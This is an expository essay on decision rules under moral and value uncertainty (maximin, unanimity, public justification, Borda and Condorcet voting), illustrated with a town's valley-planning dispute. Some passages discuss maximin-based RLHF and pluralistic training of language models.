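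Mixing in the weighted sum works better than ignoring views held by fewer than, say, five residents, which would leave the smallest minorities with no protection. With e at 0.2, even a Heritage score of zero can't lower the Mixed plan's figure by more than 6.4 points. Minimax regret selects the Mixed plan in both versions of the example, because Heritage never falls more than 50 points short of its best option.

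If one theory scores every plan at zero, maximin ranks the plans equally and gives the planner no reason to study the question further. Sadler (2015) reports in *Minimax and the value of information* that Savage recommended minimax regret because of a similar objection, that someone who chooses by the worst case might ignore even "extensive" information. Sadler adds that Giovanni Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret can have the same flaw.

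The two rules also require different comparisons between value systems, because a council has to judge who is worse off to use maximin and who loses more to use minimax regret. If the council adds 10 points to all of Equality's scores, the Mixed plan's lowest score rises to 40 and maximin selects it over Small works. This shift doesn't change the choice under minimax regret, although stretching Equality's scores did.

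Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the result even if that option isn't selected. Suppose someone proposes selling the valley and dividing the money equally, which scores 5 for Prosperity, 5 for Nature and 100 for Equality. The Mixed plan now falls 70 points short of Equality's best option. The largest regret for Small works is only 65, so the rule switches to Small works. The proposal doesn't change the result under maximin or the weighted sum.

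A defender can reply that the sale matters because it shows how much the Equality residents are giving up. This is reasonable if the sale could really happen. But anyone who can put extreme proposals on the agenda can then influence the choice without wanting any of them to succeed.

### Tossing for the valley

A council that applies maximin to expected scores should prefer the coin toss between the Dam and the Reserve to every sure option, because the toss's lowest expected score, 50, is higher than theirs. Including a 17 per cent chance of the Mixed plan raises the lowest expected score to just under 51.

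But nobody receives an expected score. If the council instead applies maximin to the possible results, the toss is as bad as the Dam, because the losing side gets zero.

The residents' own attitudes to risk don't settle the choice in favour of the toss either. If the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Prosperity's residents prefer the Mixed plan, which is worth 60 to them, to the toss, which is worth 50. Nature's residents are indifferent because both options are worth 50 to them. Only the 20 Equality residents prefer the toss.

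Expected scores are more meaningful when there are many separate decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot a thousand questions will get results close to the average. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses this idea to choose between language models, assigning each a probability instead of naming a single winner. In its data from LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini was substantially more popular with users writing in languages other than English. On new votes, lotteries designed to be robust across groups had a higher win rate in the worst-served group and a modestly lower one in the best-served groups.

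### Training language models for the worst-served group

Researchers have also applied maximin to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model averages the preferences of different groups. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

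Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, fits several reward models. An algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. At each training step, MaxMin-RLHF then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2 and film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent wanted positive reviews, and a minority of 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger experiment with the model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated people with opposing preferences. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, for three pairs of groups. Where the groups differ in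 size, the smaller one is listed second.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on lopsided data, with no loss to the majority. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the gains are about 1 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also judged the answers.

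Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied cases where the worst-served group is also small. A group's size does not affect maximin once the group's scores are known, but a small group provides little data for learning them. On film reviews, they found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20 per cent to achieve rough parity with the majority. Their own method learns shared preferences from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. When the minority was 1 per cent, this raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a system that knew the true preferences. On mathematics problems, the new method did better with minorities of up to 10 per cent, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 and 20 per cent.

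Another criticism is that MaxMin-RLHF optimizes only for the worst-served group at each step and discards information from the others. *APPA* (2026) keeps some weight on every group throughout training, much as the mixed rule does, and reports that this improves both average and worst-group results.

Designers can also apply maximin to several goals for one response. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained an emotional-support chatbot by generating eight candidate replies at each turn and scoring each for practical progress and emotional quality. They taught the model to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest. The lower score averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained to imitate human replies. The same AI judge scored the training and test replies, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came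 from using the lower score instead of the sum of the two.

All these methods produce one way of responding for everybody. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead trained a model that accepts each user's weights in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts practice towards the weights that the model currently serves worst. The largest gains over other methods came for weights that a fixed choice of practice weights had neglected. Maximin determines which weights the model practises on, but each user still gets a response based on their own weights, so improving one user's answer doesn't require making another's worse.

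## Acting only where all value systems agree

A more cautious council could leave two plans unranked unless every value system it takes seriously ranks the same one higher. Other rules treat the Pareto principle as a minimum condition, but this one ranks plans by that principle alone. The result is a partial ordering, meaning a ranking with gaps. A gap differs from a tie because a small improvement to one plan, such as a footpath beside the Dam, would break a tie but need not fill a gap.

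### Rankings with gaps

Around 1970, Sen proposed using partial orderings to compare total welfare when we don't know the exact exchange rate between one person's welfare and another's. In his example, Nero enjoys himself while Rome burns and the other Romans suffer. To conclude that total welfare fell, we only have to rule out the exchange rates at which Nero's pleasure outweighs everyone else's losses. Sen's method keeps only the rankings that hold at every plausible exchange rate, so a narrower range of rates leaves fewer pairs of outcomes unranked.

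If the town's council rules out no weights at all, it can't rank a single pair of plans.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Dam or Reserve | Prosperity | Nature, Equality |
| Dam or Mixed plan | Prosperity, Equality | Nature |
| Dam or Small works | Prosperity, Equality | Nature |
| Reserve or Mixed plan | Nature, Equality | Prosperity |
| Reserve or Small works | Nature, Equality | Prosperity |
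| Mixed plan or Small works | Prosperity, Nature | Equality |

All four plans therefore remain options. If the council accepts only the weights from the postal and doorstep surveys and those in between, Small works has a lower weighted sum than every other plan at all of these weights. The other three remain unranked. With Equality's weight fixed at 0.20, the council could put the Dam first only if it were sure that Prosperity's weight was above 0.41.

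The philosopher Isaac Levi used a slightly different test, which keeps every option that comes out best under at least one weighting of the values. In the town, this removes Small works, because under every weighting some other option beats it. Pairwise unanimity keeps Small works because no single option beats it under every weighting. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) explains that Levi traced unresolved conflicts either to a lack of time for reconciling values or to the absence of a uniquely correct trade-off. It adds that some ethical theories forbid the trade-off, as when Kantians hold that putting a price on people violates their dignity.

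If several options pass Levi's test, the chooser uses a further value to decide among them. A council that cared about the worst served would then choose the Mixed plan over the Dam and the Reserve. London and Mohseni note that such choices need not maximise any utility function.

The same approach can describe one undecided person. The sets of utility functions that Kurata and Nakamura use for this purpose come from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), who dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory. A resident torn between Prosperity and Nature would not rank the Dam and the Reserve against each other, but would still prefer a coin toss between them to Small works, because the toss has higher expected utility under both utility functions.

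### Choosing among what is left

The council still has to do something about the valley. Spizzirri objects that a final choice needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgement, and that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the search for a common measure until it is time to act. Asking a human each time would also be impractical for a machine that makes many decisions.

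The charge of hidden weighting is partly right in the town's case. The Mixed plan has the highest weighted sum only if Equality's weight is below about 0.17, so a council that picked it as the obvious compromise would be acting as if Equality counted for less than its 20 per cent share of residents. But a single pick doesn't show that the council holds such weights, since it may have drawn lots or followed a further value, as Levi suggests. A council that picked Small works couldn't be following a hidden weighted sum.

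A series of choices is harder to defend than a single choice. Suppose the council switches from the Dam to the Reserve, and later from the Reserve to a cheaper Dam that scores one point lower than the original on every value system. It could defend each switch, because the two plans involved are unranked, but it ends up with a plan that everyone considers worse than the one it started with. The council can avoid this without weighting the value systems if it remembers which plans it has turned down and refuses any plan that is unanimously worse than one of them.

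### Looking harder at the options

The council may be able to find a better plan before it has to pick. London and Mohseni illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, so one's gain seems to be the other's loss. Then they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. There are several ways to divide the orange, and one of them gives both what they want.

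London and Mohseni's basic theorem concerns an agent with one utility function who splits an option into two more specific versions. Its two main conditions are that the agent's current score for the option equals the score the agent expects to give it after further thought, and that the agent thinks the versions may differ in value. The expected value of the best available option then rises, because the agent can take the better version instead of an average of the two. If Prosperity's residents score the Mixed plan at 60 because it could use either of two sites, worth 70 and 50 to them, separating the sites gives them an option worth 70.

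With several value systems, the site that is better for one may be worse for another, so the council has an extra option but the same conflict. But suppose an upstream site scores 70 for Prosperity, 60 for Nature and 46 for Equality, while a downstream site scores 50, 40 and 14, which average to the Mixed plan's original scores. The upstream site beats Small works on all three value systems, so the council can drop Small works without deciding how much weight each value system gets.

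Another of their theorems covers a full dilemma, in which one value favours an act and a second value favours the alternative. If the agent's beliefs about what refinement might reveal allow for a range of results in which one new version is best on both values, there is a positive probability of finding such a version. London and Mohseni call this condition mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no such version exists. But the theorem therefore assumes that the agent sees some chance of success, and it doesn't show that the chance is large. To end the town's conflict completely, a new plan would have to serve Prosperity as well as the Dam does and Nature as well as the Reserve does. The upstream site falls 30 points short on Prosperity and 40 points short on Nature.

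Refinement also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if the loss from taking each step is constant and the expected gains keep shrinking, the agent should continue until the next step's expected gain is smaller than that loss. An agent with one utility function can compare the two directly. A council that refuses to weigh its value systems against each other can't add up the gains, so it would have to agree separately on when to stop.

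### Laws that every reasonable person can accept

The best-known unanimity rule in politics is the public justification principle, under which a government may use its power only in ways it can justify to every reasonable person. Its supporters, including Rawls and Gerald Gaus, are called public reason liberals. The principle forbids laws that fail this test but doesn't require a government to enact those that pass. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether uncertainty about morality supports the principle.

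They assume that someone who is morally uncertain should maximise expected choiceworthiness. They hypothesise that governments in this position should follow a rule of enforcing only publicly justified laws. A rule can be worth following even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, a government might do best never to torture anyone, even if torture would be right in an extremely rare case, because the risk of using it wrongly is much greater.

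It isn't obvious whose credences a government should use. Barrett and Schmidt describe three possibilities:

- The argument could address one uncertain person at a time, using that person's own credences.
- It could use the range of credences that a rational person might have, which would exclude high confidence in a deeply racist view but allow many different divisions between, say, libertarianism and consequentialism.
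- It could treat a society as having credences of its own, drawn from its members' beliefs. Someone would then have to decide whose beliefs to include and how to combine them.

They don't choose between these, though they think the rational range arguably gives the most philosophical grounding.

Rawls and Gaus both hint at a simple argument for the hypothesis. Suppose that for every proposed law, at least one reasonable person judges correctly whether it is justified. Then a government that enforces only laws no reasonable person objects to will never enforce an unjustified one. Barrett and Schmidt object that this argument covers only the risk of enforcing bad laws, not the risk of failing to enforce good ones, and that it leaves out how serious either mistake would be.

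A simple inequality shows what a better argument needs. Let q be the probability that a law is justified, A the harm of enforcing it if it isn't, and B the harm of failing to enforce it if it is. Enforcing the law has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

qB > (1 − q)A

The hypothesis requires this to be uncommon among laws that some reasonable person rejects, and the losses to be small when it does happen. Barrett and Schmidt offer four considerations in its favour:

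- A reasonable person's objection is evidence that the law is wrong, which lowers q.
- Public reason liberals may be right that imposing a law on people who reasonably reject it is disrespectful or damages social trust. This possibility lowers both q and B.
- Many moral theories contain a presumption against coercion, and no plausible theory contains a presumption in favour of it. This raises A.
- Public justification can be a low bar, which a law clears if everyone finds it better than nothing. Fewer laws then fail, and those that do are laws that somebody considers terrible.

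They consider the low bar essential. In one example, two people would both find having no law disastrous. Both find Law 1 acceptable, while Laws 2 and 3 are each great for one person and disastrous for the other. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enact nothing. With the low bar, it can enact Law 1, which someone with equal credence in the two views would probably choose too.

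In the town, the result depends on how people feel about doing nothing, because a group that is content with the status quo can block every plan. Suppose that leaving the valley alone would score 10 for Prosperity, 30 for Nature and 25 for Equality. The Mixed plan and Small works would pass. The Dam would fail because its Nature score is too low, and the Reserve because its Prosperity score is too low. A planner who would otherwise have built the Dam would lose 4.5 points of expected choiceworthiness by building the Mixed plan instead. But if Equality's residents scored doing nothing at 50, no plan would pass, and the valley would stay as it is, with an average score of 25.

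Barrett and Schmidt's main objection to the hypothesis concerns laws with very high stakes. A tax on meat might prevent a vast amount of animal suffering with little moral downside, yet some reasonable people would reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Lowering the standard until the tax passes doesn't solve the problem, because stricter laws would protect more animals and one of them would eventually fail the lowered standard. Even if q is only 5 per cent, enforcing such a law is better when B is more than 19 times A, and factory farming kills more than 100 billion animals a year. Similar disputes arise over people in other countries and in the far future, so the exceptions are systematic.

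A public reason liberal could reply that anyone who denies the moral status of animals is unreasonable. Barrett and Schmidt reject this because the denial has a real chance of being right and is a serious position in academic debate. They also consider counting people as reasonable only if they are morally uncertain, so that even a small credence in animals' moral status would lead them to accept the tax. But someone who follows My Favorite Theory could be uncertain and still ignore that credence. Excluding everyone who reasons this way would leave a public made up mostly of academic philosophers.

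They conclude that moral uncertainty supports treating public justification as a weighty principle that other considerations can override, rather than as a veto. Preferably, the principle should also come in degrees, so that the case against a law is stronger when a larger number of reasonable people object to it or when their objections are more serious.

This follows naturally from judging the rule by expected choiceworthiness, since an absolute veto will rarely come out best in a weighted sum. The version that comes in degrees is close to a weighted sum, because it depends on how many people object and how strongly. It differs by giving extra weight to objections against coercion. A strict public reason liberal would dispute the starting point and say that people are owed a justification regardless of how probable their views are. Barrett and Schmidt leave open whether bargaining or voting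 between moral theories would support a stricter principle.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Public reason liberals disagree about whether a law must rest on reasons that everyone shares. Barrett and Schmidt argue that moral uncertainty doesn't support this requirement, because ignoring an unshared reason amounts to giving it no credence. But people can also agree on a law for reasons that contradict each other.

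Suppose the town is considering an embankment that will either attract a factory or create a wetland. Paul wants the factory, Nora wants the wetland, and each expects the outcome they want.

| | Paul | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Score if a factory comes | 10 | −20 |
| Score if a wetland forms | −20 | 10 |
| Own estimate of the chance of a factory | 80% | 20% |
| Expected score by own estimate | 4 | 4 |

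Both prefer the embankment to doing nothing, which scores zero. Yet whatever happens, one of them will lose twice as much as the other gains. Paul should favour the embankment only if the chance of a factory is above two-thirds, and Nora only if it is below one-third, so no single estimate of that chance could justify the embankment to both. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. One might still let Paul and Nora bet their own money on the result, but a council meant to serve them both has good reason to hesitate.

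The problem also undermines Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum when people hold different beliefs. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts the results of Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995, 1998). Suppose that society and every person in it maximise expected utility, and that tastes are diverse enough that each person cares about some difference between outcomes to which everyone else is indifferent. If society must also follow unanimous preferences, it can give positive weight only to people who share the same beliefs, so if everybody's beliefs differ, one person becomes a dictator.

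Bets that affect only Paul show why. Nora is indifferent between them, so the Pareto principle requires society to rank them as Paul does. If Paul has any weight, society must use his estimate of the chance of a factory. By the same argument, it must use Nora's estimate if she has any weight, but it can't use both 80 and 20 per cent.

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) tried to solve this problem by giving each person a set of plausible probabilities. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Unanimity then requires society's set to lie within the overlap of the sets of everyone who has positive weight. If Paul thinks the chance of a factory is between 40 and 90 per cent, and Nora thinks it is between 10 and 60 per cent, society can respect both views by using probabilities from 40 to 60 per cent. Their spurious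 agreement also disappears, because neither of them is now confident that the embankment is better than nothing. If the sets don't overlap, society still has to ignore someone.

Nakamura shows that the difficulty remains even when some probabilities can be more plausible than others. In his model, an implausible probability can count against an option only if the option does much worse under it. Society can give everyone positive weight only if there is at least one probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Paul's single most plausible figure is 50 per cent and Nora's is 51, society has to give Paul or Nora no weight, even if they both see nearby figures as almost equally plausible.

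Danan and his co-authors also proposed respecting unanimity only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Society then no longer has to approve Paul and Nora's embankment. Its tastes are a weighted sum of individuals' tastes, and each of its beliefs must be an average of beliefs that individuals find plausible. This seems the most promising repair, since it rejects an agreement only when the people who agree could have conflicting tastes. But it gives the council far fewer unanimous preferences to use, and none for choices like the one between the Dam and the Reserve.

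### Counting people who reserve judgement

The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't take into account people who can't decide. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) include them by adding a companion principle that if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. They apply this principle to uncertain beliefs as well as uncertain tastes.

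Spurious unanimity makes this principle more restrictive than the original. In their example, the status quo is worth zero to two politicians, Ann and Bob. A reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Neither can call the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform would have an expected value of 10 for Ann at 80 per cent and for Bob at 20 per cent. Under the principle, society therefore can't call the status quo at least as good either. But the average of their scores under the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weighs them equally has to prefer the status quo.

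Kurata and Nakamura prove that the conflict is general. When tastes are diverse, society can give weight to several people only if they all hold the same single probability. Otherwise one person's tastes determine everything, even if everyone has the same set of plausible beliefs.

Kurata and Nakamura restrict the new principle, like the ordinary one, to choices on which tastes agree. Suppose Ann and Bob would both gain 30 from the reform in the first state and lose 70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70 per cent likely. Ann thinks the probability is between 60 and 80 per cent, and Bob thinks it is between 20 and 30. Neither is willing to call the reform at least as good as the status quo. The rule of Danan and his co-authors would still let society adopt 80 per cent as its only estimate of that probability and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's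 restricted principle prevents this by requiring society to keep at least one estimate between 30 and 60 per cent. More generally, for any selection of one plausible belief from each person, society must keep some average of the selected beliefs.

Kurata and Nakamura need no such restriction in their paper on uncertain tastes, where everyone accepts the same probabilities. The ordinary Pareto principle allows society to discard utility functions that everyone considers plausible. If every resident of the town were torn between Prosperity and Nature, nobody would rank the Dam against the Reserve. Because there would be no agreement to overrule, the council could keep only Prosperity's scores and declare the Dam better. The new principle forbids this. When everyone has the same set of utility functions, the two principles together require society to have that set too.

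The council would then be as undecided as its residents, but it must still choose a plan for the valley. For beliefs, Kurata and Nakamura suggest keeping an incomplete ranking as the common basis and completing it in a separate step, for example by judging each option by its lowest expected utility. The council could do the same with values. It would need to justify the second step, but it could be open about which parts of its decision came from agreement and which from the added rule.

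### Overruling theories that agree

Szabo and Modgil, who let a theory's weight vary from one action to the next, give a different reason to depart from unanimity. In a second version of their firefighting robot's dilemma, both of the robot's theories favour saving the insulin in the left room over the patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise predicts consequences, scores the left room 4 and the right room 3.

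The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Because the robot has very little computing power, it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory has to predict consequences, then rescales the credences to add up to one. In the left room, both theories rely on prediction, so their credences stay the same and the credence-weighted total is 2.2. In the right room, two-level utilitarianism can use a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises from 0.4 to about 0.87 and the total is 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient in the right room, although both theories rank that action lower.

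Szabo and Modgil illustrate the parallel to Simpson's paradox with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the standard account, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the robot assesses the right room mainly with the theory that gives high scores to both rooms. Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible whenever two conditions hold. First, context can produce any set of weights. Second, if one theory scores an action higher than another theory scores its rival, some set of weights puts that action first. Their weighted sum meets both conditions.

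The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't show that the robot chose well. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the theory still scores the left room one point higher. But the totals become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, and the robot saves the insulin. Adding a constant to a theory's scores would never change the choice under an ordinary weighted sum, but it does here. The robot's decision therefore depends on a comparison of levels that many moral theories don't support.

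The robot's underlying worry is that the blockade may end soon, which would make the insulin matter less than the robot predicts. It could account for this directly by lowering both theories' scores for the left room. If both theories then favoured saving the patient, the robot could do so without overruling either.

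## Voting among value systems

A decision-maker can't compute a weighted sum across value systems if some of them only rank the options. William MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. It ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which of those two gaps is larger. In 2016, MacAskill proposed holding a vote instead, with each value system getting votes in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Voting needs only rankings, so the decision-maker doesn't have to find a common scale.

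For this purpose the town's table of scores shrinks to three ballots.

| | Weight | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 0.45 | Dam | Mixed plan | Small works | Reserve |
| Nature | 0.35 | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works | Dam |
| Equality | 0.20 | Reserve | Dam | Small works | Mixed plan |

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Stated in full, Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no procedure for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

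- It works for any rankings the voters submit.
- Its result ranks every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

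Every rule that uses only rankings therefore gives something up.

| Rule | What it gives up | Choice in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Independence | Dam |
| Instant runoff | Independence | Reserve |
| Pairwise majority | A ranking without cycles | Reserve |
| My Favorite Theory | The ban on dictators | Dam |
| Unanimity | A ranking of every pair | None |

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those votes to the next choice on each ballot, and repeats this until one option has a majority. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because voters can sometimes make an option win by ranking it lower.

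The first condition is hard to give up. Cycles can't arise if voters' rankings fit certain patterns, but *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) points out that no democracy could have a constitution that throws out all the ballots whenever they don't fit. Many voting theorists have instead accepted rules that violate independence. The other option is to use more information than rankings. If people's utilities are comparable, their weighted sum satisfies both unanimity and independence, but then the council again needs the common scale that voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

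### Two winners from the same ballots

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. In the town, the Reserve beats each of its three rivals by 0.55 to 0.45. The Borda count gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, multiplied by that voter's weight. The Dam gets three points from Prosperity, none from Nature and two from Equality, for a weighted total of 1.75. The Reserve gets 1.65, the Mixed plan 1.6 and Small works 1.0.

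The rules disagree because an option's Borda score is also the sum of its vote shares in all its head-to-head contests. The Dam narrowly loses to the Reserve, with 0.45 of the vote, but wins 0.65 against each of the other two plans. (For the same reason, Borda scores arise when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.) MacAskill and colleagues compare two tennis players, one who beats everybody in tiebreaks and another who loses to her by two points but beats everyone else in straight sets, and don't think it is obvious which should win the tournament. The question is more pressing in the town, where 55 per cent of the residents rank the Reserve first but the Borda count still selects the Dam.

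### Why MacAskill prefers the Borda count

MacAskill and colleagues' first argument concerns a judge, Julia, who is fairly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She divides her credence among three theories. A utilitarian theory (35 per cent) ranks conviction first, the retrial second and acquittal last. Common-sense morality (34 per cent) ranks the retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. A theory based on duties (31 per cent) ranks acquittal first, the retrial second and conviction last. Under My Favorite Theory, Julia should convict, although the two theories that rank conviction last have nearly two-thirds of her credence. The Borda count selects the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

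Condorcet methods, which always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, also select the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that raising one's credence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's ranking. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this the key reason for preferring the Borda count.

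In the example, a military commander named Jane has four plans for getting aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five moral views. She uses a Condorcet method that picks the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is plan D. Then she hears new arguments for a strict view about killing civilians and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4, lowering the others in proportion. The method now picks plan B, which the strict view ranks below D. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has this flaw in some elections. With the Borda count, the same change in credence moves the choice from plan A to plan D, which the strict view ranks higher.

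However, this flaw occurs only when there is a cycle. If one option is the Condorcet winner before a theory gains credence and another is the winner afterwards, the second must have gained votes against the first, so that theory must prefer the second. The town's planner could therefore use a Condorcet method without meeting the problem, as long as some plan always beats each of the others.

MacAskill and colleagues also use the condition to argue against the two-stage method that Tarsney tentatively prefers. Suppose a theory that only ranks options has a credence of 4/9 and prefers A to B to C. Two other theories have scores that can be compared with each other. One, with a credence of 2/9, gives A, B and C 20, 10 and 0 points, and the other, with a credence of 3/9, gives them 0, 10 and 20. Together, the two scoring theories narrowly favour C, and C wins the vote because their combined credence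 is 5/9. If the planner drops the theory with a credence of 2/9, A wins with 4/7 of the remaining credence, even though the dropped theory scored A highest. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend a single-step method that gives all the theories' scores, including Borda scores, an equal spread. They report Tarsney's reply that this method can also violate the condition when the planner is uncertain about facts as well.

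### Turning places into points

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, develops the objection that Borda points add information that has no basis. In an election, the number of candidates a voter ranks below a favourite might roughly track how strongly the voter feels. But if a moral theory has no strengths of preference, there is nothing for the points to approximate. Tarsney asks why third-from-last place should then earn exactly twice as many points as second-from-last.

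In the town the choice of points decides everything.

| Points for first, second, third and last place | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | **1.75** | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | **0.80** | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | **1.00** |

All of these rules score options by their rank, and MacAskill and colleagues say that such rules satisfy Updating Consistency. They would add that a higher rank should always earn a strictly higher score, but a council could meet that requirement with tiny differences in score and keep all four winners.

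They therefore need another condition, Cancellation, to single out the Borda count. It requires a tie between all the options if, for every pair, the planner thinks each equally likely to be the better one. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies it. Cancellation is open to doubt. If half of a planner's credence ranks A above B above C and the other half reverses the order, B looks like a sensible compromise, but Cancellation requires a three-way tie. MacAskill and colleagues answer that favouring B would be a kind of risk aversion, which they also reject when theories have scores. That answer is much weaker for a council whose town is split in the same way, because someone might choose B for being fair to both halves, whatever their attitude to risk.

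### A second Reserve

The Borda count also depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose an official adds a second Reserve to the list, identical to the first except for an uglier fence, so that every value system ranks it just below the original.

| Borda scores | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works | Second Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plans | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.00 | – |
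| With the second Reserve | 2.20 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.45 | 1.65 |

The Reserve now wins because it gains a point from every voter for beating its own copy. The Dam gains a point only from Prosperity. If the Dam's supporters respond by adding a slightly worse version of the Dam, the two original plans tie at 3.2.

The council could strike out dominated plans before voting, which would remove the copy with the ugly fence. But if Equality's residents slightly preferred that fence, the copy would stay on the list and the Reserve would still beat the Dam, by 2.45 to 2.2.

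MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Sophie can do nothing, divert a runaway train or push a man in front of it. Under the Borda count, she should divert the train. But if she learns that she can flick the switch either left or right, with the same result, the Borda count ranks doing nothing first. To fix this, they give each option a size, with sizes that add up to 1. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Splitting an option also splits its size, so Sophie should divert the train however many ways the switch can move.

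In a 2019 reply, Tarsney doubted that anyone could set these sizes in a natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts. For instance, the Reserve's share of the possible plans for the valley might depend on how many routes a fence could take.

The repair also works less well for the second Reserve than for Sophie's switch, whose two settings are exactly tied. If each of the four plans has a size of one quarter, with the two Reserves sharing one quarter evenly, the Dam still scores 0.125. But the original Reserve rises from 0.075 to 0.2 and still wins, because it gets credit for beating its copy. The council would have to treat trivial differences as ties, and someone would have to decide which differences are trivial.

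Scoring each plan against every conceivable option would keep its score from depending on which options are actually available. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this approach because nobody could work out such a score, even roughly.

### The uncovered set and maximal lotteries

Tarsney's alternative is a Condorcet method called the uncovered set, which the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied. Option A covers option B if A beats B head to head, A beats everything B beats, and every option that beats A also beats B. The rule rejects covered options and permits the rest. In the town, the Reserve covers every other plan, so it is the only permitted one. Adding a copy with an uglier fence does not change this result, and the rule never converts places in a ranking into points.

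It also handles Jane's change of mind better than the method that picked plan B. Before she hears the new arguments, plans A, B and D are uncovered. Afterwards, the uncovered plans are A, C and D, so B has been replaced by C, the plan ranked highest on the strict view. However, Jane is still left with three of the four plans and no guidance on which to choose.

A maximal lottery settles such cases by chance. It assigns probabilities to the options so that, against any rival, an option drawn from the lottery gets at least half the votes on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. MacAskill and colleagues give an example without one, in which a manager is choosing between three job applicants. He has 30 per cent credence in a view that ranks them ABC, 30 per cent in one that ranks them BCA, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them CAB. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats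 C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The maximal lottery gives A a 20 per cent chance and B and C 40 per cent each. Against A, for example, B loses by the same margin as C wins, and the two are equally likely to be drawn, so the votes split evenly on average.

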